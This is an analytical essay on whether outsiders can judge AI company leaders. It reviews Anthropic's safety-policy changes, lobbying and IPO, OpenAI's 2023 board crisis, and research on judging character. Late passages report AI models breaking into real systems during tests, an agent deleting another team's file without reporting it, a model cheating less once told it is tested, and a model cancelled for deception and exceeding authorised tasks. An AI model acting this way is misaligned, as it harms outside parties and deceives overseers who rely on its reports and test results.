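Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's reasoning on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers build it. Like Karnofsky, he expects rivals to copy a careful company's methods, and he calls this the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them.

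Amodei says the phrase does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His argument differs from Plan C because he wants influence over rivals more than a lead to use up. He thinks a company has some of that influence even when it isn't ahead and more when it is, but he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Outsiders would find it hard to check his story about job candidates, but the history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is much better documented.

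### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards that each level of dangerous capability would require. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

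GovAI explains that the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was rushing towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version made this exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the US government to act. GovAI's researchers say this made every commitment conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct that impression.

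Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people who try to use Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. But it now only recommends security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and a strong argument that AI able to automate research won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

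An appendix describes what the company still promises in relation to its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
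| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first promise is close to Plan C, because Anthropic would use its lead for safety work and resume development when the lead ran out. But Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where even one serious rival lacks strong safeguards. Its latest lead over OpenAI was so short that a close race is the most likely situation.

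The two promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic sets itself and has changed twice. In February it meant a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, gives two tests. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible reason. The second test would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define.

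In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. In July it reduced the number of staff entitled to read its unredacted risk reports. Previously everyone with regular clearance could read them, but now Anthropic only has to share them with 200 people, out of a workforce that Nolan puts at more than 5,000. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

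### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this mostly hadn't happened. It also doubted that a company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

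Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise was that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, but it acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore dropped the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

According to GovAI, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and has a financial interest in Anthropic, said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from unilateral promises to pause. He also wrote that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. GovAI also says the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt costly safeguards or stop.

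GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred dropping it because that was more honest. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. Admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report and defending the release anyway would not have the same effect.

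The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* warns that looser commitments speed up AI development, and that the faster race then becomes a reason to loosen them further. GovAI fears that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to loosen their own.

A company that cared only about winning would have wanted to be free of the promise, but it could have attracted less criticism by keeping the old wording and relying on the exception. Anthropic publicly explained its decision and took on new reporting duties. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models as well as public ones. Anthropic also set itself safety goals and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, met one in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around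 its safeguards against biological weapons.

These are real efforts, but Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results. GovAI suggested commitments that would have been harder to evade, such as a minimum number of safety staff. Anthropic has also shown that it can rewrite its commitments. This reduces the influence its restraint could have on its rivals, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model that influence depends on a convincing commitment.

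### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the dispute led it to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

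Anthropic's refusal of the government's terms is some of the best evidence that its leaders will risk a serious loss for a principle. A company that cared only about winning would probably have accepted the terms, because the designation could drive away contractors as well as the Pentagon. Anthropic kept growing quickly, and its refusal may have attracted some customers and staff, but its leaders could not have known that the damage would be so manageable.

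But the dispute was about how a customer could use Claude, not about how fast Anthropic should develop it. A company might refuse to help with surveillance and still race to build superintelligence. The dispute may also have made it harder for Anthropic to advise the government, one of the benefits its backers hope for. Amodei has tried to placate the administration on other matters. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes a public statement in which he denied that Claude was politically biased and said Anthropic remained committed to American leadership in AI.

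### What Anthropic asks of governments

If one company can't make AI safe alone, the laws it supports may matter more than its own policy. GovAI argued that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should do more to promote strong regulation.

Anthropic's record on state laws is mixed. In 2024 it asked California legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, by removing penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic was already publishing such plans, so the law required less change from it than it might from a company with no similar policy.

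In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the companies they evaluated could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

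Anthropic's experience suggests a problem with this test. In February the company said that testing often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Evaluators might find it just as hard to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, especially if a misaligned model behaved well during tests. The government then couldn't block the model, even if many experts considered it dangerous.

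Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to revise its bill after safety advocates told the company it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. The draft didn't contain everything the company eventually wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas about slowing development were too new.

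The writer Zvi Mowshowitz didn't accept this explanation. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people read a draft bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for. In his view, circulating this one as late as September showed that Anthropic could live with a compromise he considered unacceptable. He thought the company was willing to fix particular clauses but didn't recognise what was wrong with the bill as a whole. His complaint is about trust, because Anthropic's supporters had expected it to ask for more than the minimum.

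A company that cared only about winning would like a high threshold for government action and a single national law. It would have less reason to propose independent evaluators, unless it expected the alternative to be stricter. About six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly proposed much stronger legislation, including limits on how quickly AI can improve itself. Public pressure may have changed Anthropic's position, or the company may always have intended to ask for more. Its later lobbying will be better evidence than either document.

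### Models that broke into other people's systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

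A careful company should test a model's hacking abilities, but it should also check that the test is isolated from the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The incidents weaken the claim that Anthropic handles dangerous models unusually well, though they don't show that it is more careless than its rivals.

The disclosure of the incidents is more favourable evidence. Anthropic published a critical assessment of its own models only a couple of months before it sold shares to the public. A company that cared only about winning might have said less. But the owners of the affected systems could have revealed the incidents anyway, so silence would also have been risky.

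### The share sale and the MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

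Any frontier company would want this much money, so the sale is little evidence of how careful Anthropic is. The sale does change the pressures on the company, because public shareholders will expect growth. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, is supposed to protect the company's mission from such pressures.

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories made several accusations:

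- Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".
- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.
- It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.
- It is "not a safe AI company", and people should reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

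The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that people who "disagree on almost everything" had all recognised the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. The variety of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they may not agree on what should happen instead. A few have competing commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety.

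Some of the accusations are better supported than others. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record for general capability nine days before the statement. Anthropic did weaken its promises about future safeguards, but it did so openly, announcing the February change and publishing its reasons. The draft bill partly supports the accusation of self-serving lobbying. It would have restricted the government's power to block Anthropic's models, but it would also have imposed new duties on the company.

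The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as safer. This is a serious charge of inconsistency. However, a backer also needs to know whether the world would be safer if OpenAI or Google were ahead, which the statement does not address.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who helped found an organisation that sets safety standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful developer, because the company most likely to build superintelligence first has the most opportunity to cause a disaster. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to show that careful development could succeed commercially.

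### Critics and staff

Much of this criticism predates the share sale. In essays published in 2025, critics argued that Anthropic's founders had brought advanced AI closer twice, first by scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. They thought no later safety work could make up for this. Critics also accused the company of putting hidden clauses in severance agreements to stop former employees from criticising it, and of backing down only after OpenAI faced a scandal over the same practice. The RSP now says that Anthropic will not use such clauses to prevent people from raising safety concerns.

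In *Anthropic delenda est*, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, explains why a campaigner might target the company that seems most careful. She argues that Anthropic does the same harm as its competitors and also persuades people that superintelligence can be built safely, which nobody knows. In her view, Anthropic's good reputation makes the company more dangerous by weakening public demand for a halt.

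Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that Anthropic has always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing AI, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, and hackers recently used it to steal Mexican government data.

Anthropic's official statements are more confident than those of some of its staff. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, a spokesperson said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, considered today's models low risk, but The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he also said the company was not clearly on track to solve alignment. Coxon, Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith agree about much of the danger and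 differ mainly over whether someone worried about it should work for Anthropic.

Amodei's public warnings are also in dispute. Soares points to a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead discussed whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic, and Coxon soon rejected his account. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If Amodei shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, he missed an opportunity to use his prominence to warn the public. If he doesn't, Anthropic's leaders disagree about the danger that is supposed to justify the company.

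### Slowing down without a lead

On 30 November Anthropic postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Its policy didn't require this. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so the reports differ about what has stopped.

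The six-week delay is much longer than Anthropic's recent lead over OpenAI, so Anthropic could lose first place. Moving engineers off model development is also a sacrifice, unlike writing an essay or making a promise. The decision therefore counts in Anthropic's favour and suggests that its leaders may show more restraint than the RSP requires.

But a company that cared only about winning might also accept a short delay. Better security would protect its most valuable asset from theft, and the announcement came less than two weeks after the MisAnthropic Statement attacked its reputation. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to expect serious damage. Anthropic will also try a rule that makes it wait before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Its trial lasts 14 days, whereas Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60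 to 90.

The delay is in tension with Anthropic's argument in February that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Six weeks may be too short to have that effect, or Anthropic's leaders may now think the danger is greater. If a company can slow down without a clear lead, its backers have less reason to accept more racing to give it one. Supporters can reply that people noticed Anthropic's decision only because the company was at the frontier, and that a leading company's example is more likely to influence OpenAI and Google.

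Critics such as Shaya Zarkesh and Soares can accept that the delay is real and still think Anthropic has sped up the race more than a few weeks can undo. Karnofsky attributes much less of that speed to Anthropic because he expects that rivals would have taken its place. Neither side can observe how the AI industry would have developed without the company. Both will see what it does in January, when Amodei says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, even though its competitors may have moved ahead by then.

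## Can outsiders tell which leaders will behave well?

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky listed a careful AI company among his hopes, but he warned that it was hard to find reliable evidence that a company's leaders wouldn't do enormous harm. Careful and reckless leaders can both say they must move fast and raise money now to do good later, and they will do many of the same things, such as hiring quickly, releasing better models and courting investors. Karnofsky thought anyone who helps a company stay competitive should first work out how far to trust its leaders, but he knew of no failsafe way to do that.

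He didn't think the task was hopeless, because he considered the conventional wisdom about which companies were better somewhat informative and not wildly wrong. He gave no evidence for this, and his wife is president of one of the companies. But the claim is modest. A backer choosing between two companies needs only a better than even chance of being right, provided the backing has a small enough effect on the speed of the race.

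### Words and sacrifices

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can show that someone has a particular quality. The action has to be less of a burden for people who have the quality than for people who lack it, and the difference has to be large enough that only the first group will take it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to any frontier company, in recruits, customers and goodwill from officials. An essay about the dangers of AI costs almost nothing, so careful and careless companies both publish one. Delaying a model for three months costs $2 billion in lost business. A careful company values the extra safety at $1.5 billion, so its net cost is $0.5 billion. That is less than the reputation is worth, so it delays. A careless company values the safety at only $0.1 billion, so its net cost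 is $1.9 billion and it doesn't delay. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart by whether they delay.

If a reputation for being careful were worth $3 billion, both companies would delay, and outsiders would learn nothing about whether either one is careful. A careful company has to give up more to prove that it is careful when that reputation is worth more.

Most of what AI companies say about safety fails this test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. But they wanted several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None promised to go first. A company that doubts a joint pause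 will happen gives up nothing by endorsing one. Such statements may still make a common rule more likely, but they don't help a backer choose between the companies.

Outsiders can learn more from a promise that a company can't easily withdraw. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, so outsiders have good reason to discount the next pledge.

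Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its six-week delay in November are better evidence of how it will behave than its essays, because it risked losing a great deal by both. Giving up first place when AI was about to become extremely powerful would be the strongest evidence, but backers would see it only after they had given their help, when the company might no longer need them.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

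People inside a company should find its leaders easier to judge than outsiders do. On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave almost no details. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy.

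More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The letter's overwhelming support for Altman is weaker evidence of his character than it looks, because many of the people who signed it had never worked closely with him, and the directors hadn't told them what he was supposed to have done. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, and his departure put that deal at risk.

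Toner gave more details in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors, who were responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety work, couldn't tell how well those processes were working.

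Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever hadn't checked some of the stories with the people involved. He also said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

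The directors may have been wrong about how serious this was. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and found a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the old board was entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board hadn't dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never published the full findings, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own summary of an investigation into its chief executive.

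Insiders took years to reach their conclusions, and they reached different ones. Sutskever questioned Altman's motives in writing in 2017. The future founders of Anthropic asked the board to remove Altman before they left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever, publicly called on the board to resign during the 2023 crisis. Six months later he resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of what the company had secured when it made the promise.

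Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. His refusal was a costly signal, because someone who merely wanted to complain would probably have signed and kept the money.

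Leike and Kokotajlo saw far more of OpenAI than any donor or customer could, and both changed their minds only after working there for about two years or more. Early backers have to judge sooner and with less information. But a single departure is limited evidence, since other safety researchers have stayed at OpenAI.

### How well do people judge strangers?

Employers face a similar problem when they hire, and psychologists have studied how well they do. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed earlier reviews of hiring methods. It measured each method by its validity, the correlation between a candidate's score and later performance at work. A validity of 0 means the score is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

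In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. These interviews had an average validity of 0.42, the highest of any method in the analysis. Unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer can ask anything, had an average validity of 0.19. Earlier estimates were 0.51 and 0.38, but Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers see only the performance of the people they hire.

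These figures give a rough value for q, the probability that a supporter has picked the better company. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, someone who compares two random candidates and picks the one with the higher score is right with this probability:

**q = 1/2 + arcsin(validity) / π**

An unstructured interview gives a q of 56%, and a structured one gives 64%. As in the earlier example, suppose the support raises the chosen company's chance of leading by 1 point and the better company is 10 points safer. Before subtracting the harm from speed, the support reduces the risk by about 0.012 points with a q of 56% and about 0.028 points with a q of 64%. At the rate taken from Gan's model, speeding up the whole field by about seven hours would cancel the first reduction, and speeding it up by about 15 hours would cancel the second.

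A backer could judge an AI leader more or less accurately than interviewers judge job candidates. Investors can study a leader's record for years, whereas an interview may last an hour. But the interview studies measured ordinary job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor, and interviewers could learn from many similar hires, while nobody has seen how any leader behaves with a lead in superintelligence.

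Meeting a leader in person can even make a judgment worse. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked students to predict two other students' grades for that semester. The students had background information about both, including previous grades, and interviewed one of them. Their predictions correlated 0.61 with the actual grades for students they hadn't met and 0.31 for students they had interviewed. Previous grades alone would have given a correlation of 0.65. The interviewers apparently gave less weight to good evidence once they had a personal impression.

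In one version of the experiment, the person being interviewed secretly chose answers by a rule that made them effectively random. The interviewers didn't notice, and were as confident in their impressions as those who had heard honest answers. In a later study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none. A backer who has had dinner with a chief executive, or heard one on a long podcast, may likewise feel well informed without having learned much.

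People are also poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments with 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. At these rates, if half of all leaders were lying, a leader judged honest would have about a 54% chance of being honest, up from 50%.

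Most of those judges had only a person's speech or behavior to go on. OpenAI's directors did better when they had documents. Screenshots from Murati persuaded them to act on suspicions some of them had long held. A backer would similarly gain more from a company's records than from its leader's manner.

### Does power change people?

Spence's theory assumes that people already have the quality they are signalling. But a leader may sincerely intend to be careful and then behave differently once in control of the world's most powerful technology. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested a small version of this in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. They made some participants leaders, who decided how much real money they and their followers would receive. A leader could benefit the group or take more for themselves, which reduced the group's total.

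In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders took more at the group's expense when they were given more followers or more options to choose from. The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored higher on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone, a trait that a backer would have difficulty checking.

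DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) came to a more hopeful conclusion in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* They measured people's moral identity, which is how important it is to them to be caring, fair and generous. Then 102 students wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could take up to 10 points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

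Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was weak or strong. Among students who had written about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern. This evidence suggests that power makes people's existing character more visible, so a backer who chose a good person would have less to fear.

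The two papers reach different conclusions about whether good character lasts, and the first is closer to an AI leader's situation. Its leaders had real control over other people's money and made repeated decisions, whereas the students in the second had only written briefly about a time they felt powerful. Results from such exercises have often been hard to repeat. Neither experiment had stakes close to those in AI, but Bendahan and colleagues' results are a reason to rely less on how a leader behaved before becoming powerful.

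### Rating the companies

Several organisations now rate AI companies or their models, so backers don't have to rely on their impressions of leaders. The Future of Life Institute's index resembles a structured interview in that reviewers consider the same 37 indicators for every company, grouped into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June and sent a survey to nine companies, five of which replied. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

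No company scored higher than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed, with scores between 0.33 and 0.65.

This partly supports Karnofsky's claim. The experts could distinguish companies that publish detailed safety plans and test their models for dangerous abilities from companies that do little of either. They found much smaller differences among the three leaders, the companies most backers choose between. Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI is little more than the difference between a C and a C+.

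Existential safety, the area closest to most backers' fears, covers a company's strategy for preventing a catastrophe, its monitoring of its own systems and its safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in this area, and Google DeepMind got a D. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that even the more cautious companies are reckless and would probably cause a disaster. If that is right, a backer gains very little by picking the best one, because d, the difference in risk between companies, is close to zero.

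The Future of Life Institute admits that its index has weaknesses. It can't independently verify what companies say, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company that wrote excellent policies and ignored them could score well. The institute also can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it, and the index may undervalue a good safety culture. The reviewers found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The institute concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

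The institute also has its own interests. Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, helped found it, though the outside experts set the grades. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. These are only two of 37 indicators, but they reward cooperation with the institute as well as safety.

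Rankings outside the top three can also change quickly. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in about half a year, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Some of this may reflect changes in disclosure. For example, this was the first time since the index began that xAI didn't answer the survey.

### Rating the models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, measures what models do instead of what companies publish. It has 17 sets of tests, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. One set measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without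 reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios. The table below shows the index scores from the Future of Life Institute and the cheating rates from Gray Swan's tests.

| Company | Overall index score, July 2026 | A recent model | How often it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
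| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Both rankings put xAI far behind the other three companies, but they differ on which is best. Four OpenAI models cheated less than any of Anthropic's. The order changes again with the type of test. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A backer could find a test to support any of the three leading companies.

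The exact cheating rates are also uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rate as Fable 5.2, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Models from one company can also differ more from each other than the companies do. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although the same executives were responsible for both. The tests are therefore much better evidence of how well a company trained a particular model than of its leaders' intentions. Customers don't want agents that cheat, so even a company that cared only about winning would try to reduce cheating.

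Gray Swan has a close tie to OpenAI, the company at the top of its ranking. Datadog's speaker profile *Zico Kolter* lists Kolter as a co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan and as the chair of OpenAI's safety and security committee. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. None of this shows that the results are biased, but a backer should look for confirmation from a tester with no such ties.

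A model may also behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task designed to tempt it to. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate of cheating on a recognisable test could give false reassurance about how the model behaves elsewhere.

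Testers can also miss cheating. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured it by using an automated monitor to check each model's reasoning and actions. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### OpenAI in the autumn of 2026

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). It had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026) reports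 in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that these tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and how it reported what it had done.

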